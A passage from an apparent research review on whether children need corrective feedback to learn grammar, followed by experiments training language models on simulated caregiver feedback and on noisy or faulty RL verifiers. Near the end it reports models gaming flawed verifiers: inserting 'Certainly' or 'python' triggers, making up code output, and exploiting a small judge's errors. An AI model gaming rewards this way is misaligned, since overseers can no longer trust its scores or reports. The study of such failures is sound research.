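The signal is noisy, however. Watkins cites a 1986 study of a mother who responded to 53 per cent of her child's errors with a repetition or a clarification question, but gave no negative sign after 37 per cent of them. Demetras and colleagues could not tell whether mothers were reacting to grammar, pronunciation, meaning or social appropriateness, and Watkins asks whether a two-year-old could.

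In *Adult reformulations of child errors as negative evidence* (2003), Chouinard and Clark suggest how a child might recognize a correction. They studied five children between the ages of two and four, three learning English and two learning French. Adults often reword a child's sentence to check what the child meant. The child already knows the intended meaning, so if the adult's version means the same but has a different form, the child can infer that the difference is a correction and see where the error was. This inference would often be mistaken, though, because adults also reword correct sentences, including their own.

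Watkins points out that after finding a signal in parents' replies, researchers would still have to show that children can detect it, that they use it to change their grammar, and that they could not learn without it.

### Would a child need 85 repetitions?

The psychologist Gary Marcus argued that the signal is too weak to be useful. In *Negative evidence in language acquisition* (1993), he calculated that a child would have to repeat a sentence word for word at least 85 times to decide with reasonable certainty that it is ungrammatical.

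A rough calculation gives a similar figure. Suppose parents repeat 21 per cent of a child's ungrammatical sentences and 12 per cent of the grammatical ones. A child who says the same sentence 85 times can then expect about 18 repetitions if it is ungrammatical and about 10 if it is grammatical. These numbers vary by chance, so the child's best rule is to reject the sentence if parents repeat it 14 times or more. This rule is wrong about one time in eight. To cut the errors to one in twenty, the child would have to say the sentence about 180 times.

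The result depends heavily on the gap between the two rates. If parents reworded 35 per cent of ungrammatical sentences and 10 per cent of grammatical ones, fewer than 30 repetitions would give the same reliability. Parents do reword some kinds of errors that often, such as leaving out "a" or "the".

The assumption that the child judges each sentence separately is more questionable. A child who wonders whether English nouns need articles can combine the replies to "See ball", "Sun fall down" and every other sentence that lacks an article. In Morgan and colleagues' data, Adam left out a required article 2,077 times in 58 hours of recordings, or about 36 times an hour. If he could pool the replies, he would have about 180 after five hours of conversation.

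But to pool replies across sentences, the child has to know which sentences share an error. "Sun fall down" lacks both an article and a verb ending, and a parent who rewords it may be reacting to either, or to neither. A child who groups the sentences wrongly will draw the wrong conclusion even from an accurate count of the replies. Marcus's figure therefore applies to a child who treats every sentence as a separate problem. With generalisation, the child needs far fewer repetitions of any one sentence but has to guess what the replies have in common.

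The calculation also assumes that the child waits until it is nearly certain which sentences are wrong. A learner that adjusts its habits slightly after every reply, much as reinforcement learning adjusts a policy, could benefit from a weak signal long before it was that certain.

Marcus also argues that no kind of noisy feedback reaches all children at all ages for all types of error, which bears more directly on whether feedback is necessary. If children master a construction without a certain kind of feedback, that kind can't be necessary for it. In Morgan and colleagues' data on faulty questions such as "Where you cookbook?", for example, 26 per cent of the replies to Eve were recasts, but only 8 per cent of those to Adam and 6 per cent of those to Sarah. Adam's and Sarah's questions still became more grammatical. However, one kind of feedback could substitute for another, so children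 might need some feedback even if no single kind is necessary.

### Do recasts improve children's grammar?

Morgan and colleagues tested whether recasts have any effect by following Adam, Eve and Sarah from when the children first used articles until they supplied them in at least 90 per cent of the places that required one. They examined more than 9,000 uses of nouns such as "dog", which need an article or a similar word in the singular. The children left this word out almost half the time. Adults supplied it in 35 to 41 per cent of their replies to these omissions, so articles are a good test of whether recasts work as corrections.

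The researchers first checked whether each child used an article with the next noun. After a recast that supplied the article, Adam used one 23 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent after a move-on. For Eve, the figures were 29 and 37 per cent, and Sarah showed no significant difference. Adam and Eve thus seemed to do worse after recasts, but this could be because most recasts came early, when the children used few articles anyway. Comparing replies within a single recording session removes most of this bias. Of 79 such comparisons, four were statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce, with two favouring recasts and two favouring move-ons.

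A single recast might do little, but many might have a gradual effect. The total number of recasts a child had received rose as the child's grammar improved, but so does anything that accumulates over time, such as the number of animal crackers a child has eaten, an example Morgan and colleagues give. They therefore removed the upward trend and tested whether the frequency of recasts in one session helped predict the child's grammar over the following weeks better than earlier grammar alone did. Economists use the same method to test whether interest rates predict employment.

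Recasts improved the prediction for all three children, but more recasts in one session usually predicted fewer articles a few weeks later. At the longest intervals, the relationship was sometimes positive. Recasts of questions gave a similar result for Adam and Sarah, but Eve had too few recordings to test. Morgan and colleagues suggest that children take a recast as another way of saying the same thing, so they add the new form and feel free to keep the old one.

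The evidence that recasts do harm is weak. Eve's data on articles came from only 20 sessions, and the researchers kept any effect that had less than a 20 per cent probability of arising by chance, a lenient standard. They also counted recasts per noun, although adults can recast only sentences that contain an error. A child going through a bad spell makes more errors and so hears more recasts. If the spell lasts a few weeks, the recasts can predict poor grammar even if they did not cause it. Controlling for earlier grammar should reduce this problem, but the final equations for Adam's questions included only recasts. Morgan and colleagues' failure to find any benefit is more convincing, because it recurred in several analyses of two kinds of error.

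A method that looks for steady effects could still miss a recast that gave a child a sudden insight. Morgan and colleagues accept this but think such insights would usually come from elsewhere, since only about 5 per cent of the articles the children heard from adults were in recasts. A child can also discover an error by comparing any adult sentence with its own way of saying the same thing.

Correction has had more effect in experiments. According to Seedhouse, the psychologist Matthew Saxton (1997) proposed that a correct form is most informative immediately after the child's error, because the child can then see that the two forms conflict and which one the adult uses. In his experiment with irregular past tenses, children were far more willing to use the correct form if an adult had supplied it as a correction than if they had heard it as an example. Saxton and colleagues (1998) concluded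 from another experiment that the effects of correction may last for an extended period.

Because the experimenter decides how the children hear each form, periods when a child makes more errors than usual can't explain why children learn faster with correction. The result is good evidence that correction can help, but children might still learn from examples alone, only more slowly. To show that correction is necessary, an experiment would need children to keep failing without it, however many examples they heard.

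Children may also imitate a correction without giving up the error. Morgan and colleagues cite a 1992 study by Michael Farrar, in which 23-month-olds were two to three times as likely to imitate a grammatical word or ending from a corrective recast as from another kind of reply. They were also three times as likely to repeat their original error. So recasts caught the children's attention, but the children may not have taken them as corrections.

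Nikolaus and colleagues found that children's grammar improved immediately after clarification requests. An adult who asks "What?" does not supply the correct form, so a child who then says the sentence correctly must already have been able to produce it. The request may therefore help the child choose between two forms the child already uses, which is what a child with an over-broad grammar needs to do. However, the request may only make the child speak more carefully. A child who alternates between the two forms will also often follow a wrong one with a right one by chance.

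### Errors such as "choose me the ones that I can have"

Adults can correct only the errors that children make. Morgan and colleagues note that parents never present a sentence and warn a child that it isn't English, which is in effect what Gold's informant does. Correction therefore can't explain why children avoid most of the errors they could make, and something else must guide their guesses.

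Baker's puzzle about verbs such as "donate" concerns errors that children make, as Bowerman's recordings showed, and later have to give up. Most studies of recasts provide little evidence about how children stop making these errors. As Watkins points out, they mainly examined mothers' speech to two-year-olds, whereas children master the pattern of "gave Sam a dish" at a later age. Hirsh-Pasek and colleagues found in 1984 that mothers replied differently to good and bad grammar, but this difference had disappeared by that age.

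Pinker suggested that children could instead learn which kinds of verb allow the pattern. In English, verbs that allow it tend to be short words of Germanic origin, and they describe acts that can put something in another person's possession. That is why "Mom made Phil the cake" is correct and "Mom stirred Phil the cake" is not. In experiments with invented verbs, Pinker and Jess Gropen found that adults and children were more likely to use the pattern with verbs that met these conditions.

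A child who learned the conditions would stop making many of the errors, but not all of them. "Choose" meets both conditions but still does not allow the pattern, so Bowerman's child could not learn from them that "Choose me the ones that I can have" is wrong. Pinker proposed that children unlearn established errors because they keep only one form for each function, so hearing the usual form leads them to drop their own. This explains how "went" replaces "goed", but it is harder to apply to verbs such as "give", because English allows both "gave Sam a dish" and "gave a dish to Sam".

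Children could also learn which patterns are wrong from indirect negative evidence. A child who often hears "choose" but never "choose me" might conclude that the pattern is wrong. Hsu and Griffiths (2016), in *Sampling Assumptions Affect Use of Indirect Negative Evidence in Language Learning*, tested whether adults reason like this. They taught 22 people an invented language of three-word sentences about cartoon animals. Each of its four verbs allowed only some word orders. One verb appeared 18 times in subject–object–verb order but never in subject–verb–object order, which two of the other three verbs allowed.

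Two groups of participants saw the same sentences and learned in different ways which were grammatical. One group heard the grammatical sentences from an adult speaker and the ungrammatical ones from a child. The other group judged each sentence and was then told whether the judgement was right. Most people in the speaker group later rejected the combination missing from the examples, while most people in the judging group accepted it. The examples were consistent with both answers. People treated the absence as evidence against the combination when the sentences came from someone speaking the language, but not when they were items in a test.

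The judging group had received a correctness signal on every sentence, but it gave no information about sentences that never came up. It worked very well on those that did. The judging group always accepted both correct word orders for the one verb that allowed two. The speaker group accepted them only 68 and 72 per cent of the time, and many people in it assumed that each verb had a single word order. Learning from absence thus came with a tendency to reject correct sentences.

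Hsu and Griffiths found the same difference in a language with more verbs and in another with rules about contractions. But the speaker groups in all three experiments also heard ungrammatical sentences, which may have made them more willing to reject anything unfamiliar. When the researchers left these sentences out, the difference was in the same direction but only marginally significant. The experiments therefore give weaker support to the idea that people can learn from absence without any negative evidence.

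Hsu and Griffiths caution that children may not reason as adults do. Their participants also had an easy version of the problem, with 18 examples of one word order, none of the other, and only a few words to track. A child hears "donate" much less often, so its absence from any one pattern is weaker evidence.

Their results also give reason for caution about studies that rely on recordings of children. When the participants made up their own sentences, even the judging group used the missing combination with that verb only 20 per cent of the time, although most of the group thought it was correct. People mostly produce what they have heard, so a child's speech may contain few errors even if the child's grammar allows many.

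### A child who heard English but had no one to talk to

The most direct test of whether children need feedback to learn language would be to raise some without it, which would be unethical. A few children have grown up in conditions close to this by accident. Dąbrowska (2015), in *What exactly is Universal Grammar, and has anyone seen it?*, describes Jim, a hearing child of deaf parents. His parents used sign language with each other but did not sign to him. He watched television often and sometimes played with hearing children, but had very little contact with hearing adults.

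At three years and nine months, Jim spoke in sentences as short as those of a typical child a year younger. He supplied only 37 per cent of the small grammatical words and endings his sentences needed, compared with 64 to 81 per cent for other children whose sentences were equally short. He also said things like "House chimney my house my chimney". Once he began talking regularly with adults, his English improved rapidly, and by six years and eleven months he was above average for his age on most measures.

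Jim had heard plenty of correct sentences on television, so his case is evidence against the idea that hearing a language is enough to learn it. But in conversation, adults did much more than correct him. They talked about things he could see, used words suited to what he already knew, and responded to what he said. Any of these might explain his progress. To isolate the effect of correction, researchers would have to give two groups of children the same kind of conversation but correct only one group.

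## Language models trained on simulated parental feedback

With language models, researchers can correct one learner and not another. They train one copy of a small model only on speech that adults address to children, and give a second copy simulated replies to its own sentences as well. If the second copy's sentences are then more grammatical, the replies are the reason.

### How the simulations work

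Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi (2026), in *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?*, use a design with three stages:

1. Train a language model on the adults' side of the conversations in CHILDES. The model is a scaled-down GPT-2 with two layers, roughly 9 million parameters and a vocabulary of at most 5,000 words. Separate versions learned from 100,000, 1 million and 10 million words.
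2. Train a reward model on pairs of utterances, one from a child and the next from an adult. The reward model gets only the child's words and predicts how favourable the adult's reply was.
3. Sample utterances from the language model, score them with the reward model, and use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring utterances likelier.

They then compare the result with the same language model as it stood after the first stage, when it had learned from input alone.

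Two kinds of test measure the model's grammar. In a paired-sentence test, the model passes if it gives "The dogs in the park are jumping" a higher probability than "The dog in the park are jumping". The two standard collections are BLiMP and Zorro, and Zorro uses only words common in speech to children. Guessing scores 50 per cent on both. In a production test, the model generates up to 10,000 utterances and a classifier estimates how many are grammatical. Nikolaus, Agrawal and colleagues built the classifier from 20 transcripts that three people had annotated by hand (*Automatic Annotation of Grammaticality in Child-Caregiver Conversations*, 2024).

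### Which replies help

The first study to use this design concerned clarification requests. In an example from *Learning Grammar from Caregiver Feedback* (Fourtassi, 2026), a child says "Need some milk", hears "Hm?" and tries again with "I need some milk". *Communicative Feedback in Response to Children's Grammatical Errors* found that real caregivers ask such questions more often after ungrammatical sentences. *Modeling Children's Grammar Learning via Caregiver Feedback in Natural Conversations* (Nikolaus and Fourtassi, 2026) therefore rewarded a model for utterances unlikely to prompt one. The model then produced more grammatical utterances than a counterpart trained only on input, but did no better on paired-sentence tests.

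Liu and colleagues compared four kinds of feedback. *Communicative feedback* treats acknowledgements such as "yeah" as positive and clarification requests as negative. *Structural alignment* measures how much the adult reuses the child's sentence pattern, and *semantic contingency* measures how close the reply is in meaning to what the child said. *Affective feedback* measures warmth and approval. The table gives the estimated percentage-point change in the probability that an utterance is grammatical, adjusted for utterance length and made-up words.

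| Reward | After 1 million words of input | After 10 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Structural alignment | +7.7 | +6.0 |
| Communicative feedback | +3.3 | +2.4 (not significant) |
| Clarification requests only | +5.0 | +3.1 |
| Acknowledgements only | +1.7 (not significant) | +1.7 (not significant) |
| Affective feedback | −3.8 | −3.1 |
| Semantic contingency | −9.2 | −6.1 |

Even the best reward therefore made only about one more utterance in 13 grammatical. None of the four rewards reliably improved scores on BLiMP or Zorro. In models trained on only 100,000 words, the effects varied widely from run to run, and many of the words they generated did not exist. This is unsurprising, since these models produced few good sentences for the reward to strengthen.

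### Why reusing the child's pattern is informative

Liu and colleagues measure structural alignment by labeling each word with its part of speech and listing the adjacent pairs in each utterance. The score is the number of pairs that the child's and the adult's utterances share, divided by the number in the longer list. If a child says "that is a duck" and the adult repeats it, both utterances contain the pairs pronoun–verb, verb–article and article–noun, so the score is 3/3. If the child says "that a duck" and the adult replies "that is a duck", the child's pairs are pronoun–article and article–noun. Only article–noun appears in the reply, so the score is 1/3.

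Adults nearly always speak grammatically, so this score measures how closely the child's sentence resembles a grammatical one. It is therefore a noisy correctness signal, even though no adult has to intend a correction. Liu and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that competent speakers more readily reuse the well-formed parts of what a child says.

Semantic contingency can have the opposite effect. "That a duck" and "that is a duck" mean nearly the same thing, so the faulty version scores high when an adult corrects it. Liu and colleagues suggest this as a reason the reward made grammar worse, but they have not tested it.

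Structural alignment also misses some errors. If the labels distinguish only broad classes such as noun and verb, "he want juice" matches "he wants juice" perfectly, and the child receives no penalty for the mistake.

### Better grammar or safer sentences?

A model could also raise its share of grammatical sentences by avoiding difficult ones. Suppose it gets 95 per cent of simple sentences such as "that is a duck" right and 55 per cent of difficult ones, and produces equal numbers of each. Its overall rate is 75 per cent. If simple sentences come to make up 70 per cent of its output, the rate rises to 83 per cent, a gain as large as the one from structural alignment, although the model has not improved at either kind.

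Some of the sample outputs fit this account. After training on structural alignment, the model produced "he is a turtle", "you are a good boy" and "i am a monkey". After training on clarification requests, it produced "i don't know" and "can you see it?" Adjusting for length removes any advantage from brevity, but not the advantage from relying on a few familiar patterns. The training did include safeguards, penalising departures from the original model and giving a reward of −1 to very short utterances and to those still unfinished after 20 tokens.

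Liu and colleagues reply, correctly, that a learner who abandons faulty constructions should produce less varied language. But avoiding hard constructions has the same effect. Researchers would have to check whether the model makes fewer errors within the same construction, such as questions beginning with "where", to tell the two apart.

The classifier's errors add some uncertainty. It marked the valid command "come down the street" as ungrammatical and accepted "we will shall we put it all together?" A second measure, based on software that corrects grammatical errors, showed largely the same trends, so the classifier's errors probably do not explain the whole effect.

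### Why the two kinds of test disagree

Liu and colleagues trained another reward model on sentences labelled grammatical or ungrammatical, taken from BLiMP and Zorro, the same benchmarks used for the paired-sentence scores. This reward raised both those scores and the grammaticality of the language model's output. The result shows that reinforcement learning can teach these constructions when the reward contains information about them, but not that parents' replies contain that information.

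Another reason for the disagreement is that training acts directly on sentences the model produces, while many test sentences are ones it would almost never produce. According to Fourtassi, at least 40 per cent of the errors in children's ungrammatical utterances involve leaving out a required element, a type of error that BLiMP and Zorro were not designed to test. A reward that teaches a model to produce "that is a duck" instead of "that a duck" does not necessarily help it choose between "the dogs are" and "the dog are". People's judgements and production can also differ. Hsu and Griffiths' participants seldom used a word order that most of them accepted.

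The less favourable explanation is that the model learned nothing general about grammar and only changed which sentences it tends to produce. Liu and colleagues do not settle this question, but propose new paired-sentence tests built from the errors that children and models make. If a model trained on feedback also failed those tests, this explanation would be much stronger.

### Rewards for successful communication

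Other researchers have rewarded models for communicating well, which bears less directly on grammar. Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*, trained a model with 135 million parameters on 10 million words of conversation between children and caregivers. They then used direct preference optimisation on 18,000 pairs of utterances to train the model to prefer a child's real reply to an adult over a random utterance by a child. This raised its accuracy at recognising the real reply from 64.3 to 68.4 per cent, but its BLiMP score stayed close to chance, going from 56.1 to 55.6 per cent. Real children had produced both utterances in each pair, so the comparisons showed which one fitted the conversation, not which was grammatical.

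Padovani and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning with four different rewards. Two compared the model's reply with one from a larger language model, one by shared words and the other by meaning. The third was another model's rating of the reply's fluency and fit, and the fourth was based on the probability the larger model assigned to the reply. None raised the BLiMP score by more than 0.3 points, and all four slightly lowered accuracy at recognising real replies. These failures are weak evidence against feedback in general, because training was sometimes unstable and the researchers did not search for the best settings. Comparing a reply with a single answer from the larger model also penalises good replies that differ from it.

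Padovani and colleagues describe a purer test of communication by Stöpler and colleagues (2025). One model summarised a passage, and a second answered a question using only the summary. The first model was rewarded when the answer was right. This training changed how it wrote but did not improve its scores on tests of language. The reward depends on a correct answer but not on correct grammar, because a listener can tell who bit whom from "dog bite man".

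An experiment by Ma and colleagues (2025), also described by Padovani and colleagues, had more success with vocabulary. A student model and a more experienced teacher continued the same texts, and the student received a higher reward when its continuation resembled that of a model further along in training. Combining this with ordinary training on text helped the student learn words better than training on text alone.

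In 2025 BabyLM, an annual competition to train language models on at most 100 million words, added a track for learning through interaction. *BabyLM Turns 3* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) describes two example systems the organisers planned to supply. One learned from predicted caregiver responses, much like Nikolaus and Fourtassi's model. In the other, a small GPT-2 completed passages, and the much larger Llama 3.1 8B rewrote the completions to improve their grammar, coherence and relevance. The small model then trained on the rewritten text and learned to prefer it to its own completions, so it received something like a recast of every completion.

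Padovani and colleagues report a BLiMP score of 72 per cent for the system that learned from rewriting. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports 75 per cent for a GPT-2 trained without feedback on 100 million words of the competition's text, though the two systems may have differed in other ways. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) reports that no entry in the interaction track beat the models in the main text-only track. The organisers merged the tracks the next year. In the competition, feedback has not yet given small models an advantage over the best training on text. These results do not isolate the effect of feedback, because the entries also differed in design, which Bazin and colleagues found made a large difference to BLiMP scores.

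### From simulated children to real ones

The positive results show that caregivers' replies contain information about grammar that some learner can use. It is harder to say whether children can use it, partly because the simulated feedback is much less noisy than real replies. Suppose adults ask for clarification after 20 per cent of sentences that lack a subject and 10 per cent of other sentences. A child who says "need some milk" either hears "hm?" or doesn't, and needs many replies to notice the difference in rates. A reward model trained on thousands of conversations can return the probability itself, 0.2 or 0.1, every time, because its training has already combined the replies that Marcus thought a child would have to collect one by one.

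The reward models also began as DeBERTa, a language model already trained on a large amount of ordinary text. They could therefore recognise what two sentences with missing subjects have in common, which a child has to work out. This head start can't explain the gains by itself, because the reward models for meaning and warmth also started from DeBERTa, and their rewards made grammar worse. It may, though, have made the useful replies more effective than they would be for a child. Liu and colleagues add that a real child must also work out what an adult is reacting to. But they note that their transcripts leave out gestures, facial expressions and tone of voice, which could make real feedback clearer.

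Bazin and colleagues raise a more general doubt about whether such models learn as children do. In the studies they reviewed, replacing speech to children with other text had no consistent effect on grammar scores. Models trained on up to 100 million words also fell short of adults on paired-sentence tests, whereas children process syntax much as adults do by about age five, after hearing some 50 million words. A small model's errors therefore do not show what a child would get wrong without feedback. The feedback experiments support the claim that some kinds of feedback help, but they do not show that feedback is necessary, since the input-only models already produced many grammatical sentences.

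### Does human-feedback training tell us about children?

Kristensen-McLachlan, Contreras Kallens and Christiansen (2025), in *LLMs highlight the importance of interaction in human language learning*, treat a large commercial model trained only on text as an idealised learner from input, and training on human preferences as idealised feedback from a language community. They argue that if a little feedback changes how a model uses language after it has seen an enormous amount of text, theories of acquisition should give interaction a larger role.

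The evidence comes from two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, one trained only to predict text and one also trained on human preferences. Both had to choose "is" or "are" after phrases such as "The dog with the cats". People often choose "are" here because the nearest noun is plural. Across nine kinds of sentence, the correlation between the model's pattern of accuracy and people's was −0.04 for the text-only model and 0.86 for the preference-trained model. On sentences like the example, however, accuracy was 97 per cent for the text-only model and only 28 per cent for the preference-trained model.

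This is poor evidence that feedback teaches grammar, because the model with feedback made more grammatical errors. Kristensen-McLachlan and colleagues suggest that raters may have unconsciously preferred responses containing such errors, and they doubt that feedback causes the same errors in people. The model's errors may therefore resemble people's for reasons unrelated to how either learned the language. The comparison also covers only nine kinds of sentence, and the researchers say only that preference training seems to be the main difference between the two models.

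Their paper also cites better evidence, from three experiments in which people learned an invented language (Frinsel and colleagues, 2024). The learners needed feedback to master complex structures such as the alternation between "gave the book to John" and "gave John the book", the construction behind Baker's puzzle. They could learn from being told they were right as well as from being told they were wrong.

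## Experiments that add errors to the reward

To measure how errors in feedback affect learning, researchers take a task with a reliable verifier, corrupt some of the marks in a known way, train a model on the corrupted marks and test it using the verifier's original marking. In some of these experiments, the model's performance hardly dropped when a fifth of the marks were wrong. In others, the model lost nearly all of its ability because of errors that were rare at the start of training. The difference depends mostly on which answers the errors reward.

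### Errors redrawn on every attempt

Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on 374 short Python problems. Each problem has three tests, and a program's reward was the share it passed. The model wrote 16 programs per problem. With a fixed probability, the experimenters inverted all the test results for those 16 programs, making a new random draw each time the problem came up. They scored the model on 90 other problems, using the true test results. It had scored 0.487 before training. Each score below is an average over two evaluations late in training and three to six runs per setting.

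| Groups inverted | Score | Difference from clean training, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.890 | |
| 5% | 0.882 | −0.8 (−4.3 to +2.7) |
| 10% | 0.884 | −0.6 (−3.0 to +1.8) |
| 20% | 0.884 | −0.6 (−2.9 to +1.8) |
| 30% | 0.870 | −2.0 (−4.2 to +0.2) |
| 40% | 0.806 | −8.4 (−13.1 to −3.8) |
| 50% | 0.355 | −53.5 (−107.3 to +0.3) |

At error rates up to 20 per cent, the observed loss stays under one point, but the intervals include losses of three or four points, so the experiment doesn't show that such errors are harmless. The sharp drop at 40 per cent, in runs of fixed length, fits the (1 − 2*p*) formula, which leaves only a fifth of the original signal. At 50 per cent, final scores varied so much between runs that the interval extends beyond the range of possible scores.

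An ordinary training setting affected the best score more than moderate noise in the rewards did. When Plesner and colleagues kept the rewards clean but stopped the model from sampling its least likely word choices, the best score fell from 0.900 to 0.829. Inverting the rewards in 30 per cent of groups lowered it by only two points.

They also compared four ways of corrupting 10 per cent of the results. Inverting whole groups gave a best score of 0.891, and inverting one test's results for all 16 programs gave 0.893. Inverting all the results of individual programs gave 0.864, and inverting single results gave 0.854. Some of these figures come from only two runs, but the first two methods also gave higher scores than the last two with a second model, GLM4 9B.

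A likely reason is that inverting a whole group has no effect when all 16 programs are right, because their rewards stay equal and produce no update. If each program has its own 10 per cent chance of inversion, 81 per cent (1 − 0.9¹⁶) of these groups contain at least one false mark. The update then lowers the probability of some right programs, and groups in which every program is right become more common as the model improves. Whole-group inversion is therefore a mild test. It's also hard to think of an ordinary fault that would make a verifier pass every wrong program and fail every right one at random moments.

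Other experiments show that even when errors are purely random, the error rate alone doesn't predict the damage. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes one in which Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards of 40 per cent of questions. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0 per cent on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, compared with 75.9 per cent after clean training, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they flipped 30 per cent. In another study in the survey, El Mansouri and colleagues found that independent flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. They had trained without clipping, the safeguard against large updates, and restoring it in a short test recovered about 6 points.

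### Wrong answer keys

Unlike these flips, mistakes in an answer key are permanent. Zhu and Kang (2026) studied these mistakes in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They replaced the correct answers to some mathematics problems with wrong answers that the model itself had produced. They started from a set of such answers that earlier researchers had built, and found that at least 16 per cent were actually right. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checking software had missed that two expressions were equal. After they removed these cases, 12,769 problems remained.

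Each wrong key rewarded a mistake that the model already tended to make. Accuracy averaged over five benchmarks was 1.5 points lower with 10 per cent wrong keys than with all keys correct, and the gap grew steadily to 9.8 points when every key was wrong. No share of wrong keys was small enough to be harmless. With every key wrong, the model earned on average 149 per cent more reward than it did with correct keys, because its own mistakes were easier for it to reproduce than the right answers.

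Zhu and Kang then tried five published improvements to GRPO with half the keys wrong. None did consistently better than plain GRPO, and all remained 3.1 to 7.3 points below clean training. One of the five was Cai and colleagues' forward correction, which Zhu and Kang supplied with the true error rates. It fails because it uses only the overall share of wrong keys and applies the same weights to every problem, whether or not that problem's key is wrong. If the key lists 398 as the product of 17 and 24, the corrected update still makes the model more likely to answer 398 and less likely to answer 408, which is correct.

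Human annotators make such mistakes too. Zhu and Kang checked a random sample of 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for training models to translate questions into database queries, and found faults in 372 of them, or 62 per cent. They corrected these by hand, then trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on the original examples and on the corrected ones. They tested the models on a benchmark that others had corrected. Training on the original examples rather than the corrected ones lowered accuracy by 5.7 to 12.1 per cent, even for very large models. The forward correction again brought no consistent improvement.

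### Tests that let wrong programs pass

A permanent error need not do so much harm. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, used MBPP, the same collection of Python problems that Plesner and colleagues used. Its tests accept some wrong programs, the same ones every time. Zhang trained two copies of a small coding model on 250 problems, rewarding one with the original tests, about three per problem, and the other with a newer set of about 105 per problem. Everything else was identical, and Zhang fixed the main analysis before collecting the data.

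After 400 training steps, the weak tests had inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. When Zhang used the larger test sets to score both copies on new problems, the copy trained on weak tests scored only 0.20 points lower than the copy trained on strong tests, and a gap above 0.75 points was unlikely given the data. Results were similar for two other model families. Zhang also checked all 2,821 programs that passed the weak tests but failed the strong ones, and confirmed bugs in about 48 per cent of them.

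Weak tests still pass nearly every correct program, so a correct program gets at least as much reward as an incorrect one. On the affected problems, weak tests therefore shrink the advantage of being correct, whereas a wrong answer key reverses it by rewarding only the mistaken answer. This difference probably explains the contrast between Zhang's result and Zhu and Kang's better than permanence does, since both kinds of error are permanent.

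The share of rewards going to wrong programs didn't grow during Zhang's training, so the models were not learning to exploit the weak tests. All 55 wrong programs in the largest class of errors were different, and untrained models made the same kinds of mistake. But these models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and a more capable model or a longer run might find a wrong solution that is easier to write than the right one.

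Zhang's findings also affect how to interpret the experiment by Plesner and colleagues, who used MBPP's original tests for their "true" results. Their score of 0.890 is the share of weak tests passed, so the share of correct programs may be lower. The comparison between clean and noisy training is less affected because they used the same tests to score both.

### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

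In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added specific errors to an otherwise perfect verifier. They trained models on arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where a program can check every answer exactly.

Moderate random errors slowed learning but had little effect on where it ended. So did a fault that rejected right answers in one common format, because the models gave up the format and then learned normally. Faults that accepted wrong answers did lasting damage:

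- When the verifier accepted near misses, accuracy rose but levelled off below what clean training achieved. By about step 50 nearly every wrong answer was close enough to pass, so almost all answers, right or wrong, earned the same reward and learning stalled.
- When it accepted any response containing "Certainly", the model began its responses with that word and otherwise reasoned mostly as before. By Gupta and Joshi's account, its accuracy levelled off at 64.3 per cent, compared with 85.6 per cent after clean training.
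- When it accepted any response containing "python", the model began to write code that it had no means of running and made up the output. Accuracy fell to 0.6 per cent.

The trigger words "Certainly" and "python" did different amounts of damage because different behaviour came with them. A model can open with "Certainly" and still do the sum, but for these models "python" came with a way of answering that replaced the sum. Gupta and Joshi report that the damage also depended on how often the model produced the trigger before training and how much extra reward the trigger earned. The models did not exploit a fault that accepted the trigger only half the time.

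The initial error rate predicted these outcomes poorly. In one comparison, a verifier that accepted some wrong answers on only one side of the right answer caused a collapse, while one that accepted them on both sides, and so made more errors, caused only a plateau.

Plesner and colleagues saw something similar when they replaced the Python tests with a judge, a language model that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the trained model's score peaked at 0.871, against 0.900 with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the reward from the judge kept rising. Both judges accepted over 90 per cent of correct programs, but a larger share of the programs the small judge accepted were wrong. The trained model seems to have exploited the small judge's errors, although there was only one run per judge and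 Plesner and colleagues did not identify a particular trick.

### Correcting a real verifier's errors

Cai and colleagues first tested their corrections on simulated errors, using a verifier that accepted 10 per cent of wrong answers and rejected 20 per cent of right ones. With either correction, the models did nearly as well as models trained without these errors. They then tested the corrections on a real rule-based checker for mathematics, which mainly errs by rejecting right answers written in an unexpected form. The table gives average accuracy on six benchmarks, in per cent. "Appeals" means that a small language model rechecked rejected answers and could overturn the rejection.

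| Reward | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 20.3 | 45.2 | 12.6 | 25.2 |
| Rule-based checker | 31.6 | 50.8 | 15.9 | 41.1 |
| Language-model judge | 27.0 | 49.6 | 8.7 | 29.6 |
| Checker with appeals | 30.1 | 51.2 | 14.1 | 39.3 |
| Appeals and forward correction | 33.7 | 53.2 | 17.3 | 43.1 |

The language-model judge did worse than the checker in every case and left Llama below its starting point. Appeals lowered accuracy for three of the four models, even though they should have repaired the checker's main fault. The forward correction, which used the appeals to estimate how often the checker wrongly rejects an answer, beat the plain checker by 1.4 to 2.4 points.

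It isn't clear that the correction produced this gain, because the corrected runs also dropped group normalisation, which might have helped on its own. In the simulated test, the forward correction worked about as well with an assumed false negative rate of 10 or 30 per cent as with the true 20 per cent. That is reassuring for anyone who has to guess the rate, but it also suggests that the correction's exact size mattered little. Running the algorithm with neither group normalisation nor the correction would separate the two effects.

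Uncorrected errors could also harm performance outside mathematics. Gupta and Joshi report that in Cai and colleagues' experiments, training with uncorrected errors cut Llama-3.2-3B's score on a set of science questions from 73.9 to 43.9. Slower learning of mathematics wouldn't explain that drop, so the errors may have made the training unstable.

### Why some models tolerate more errors

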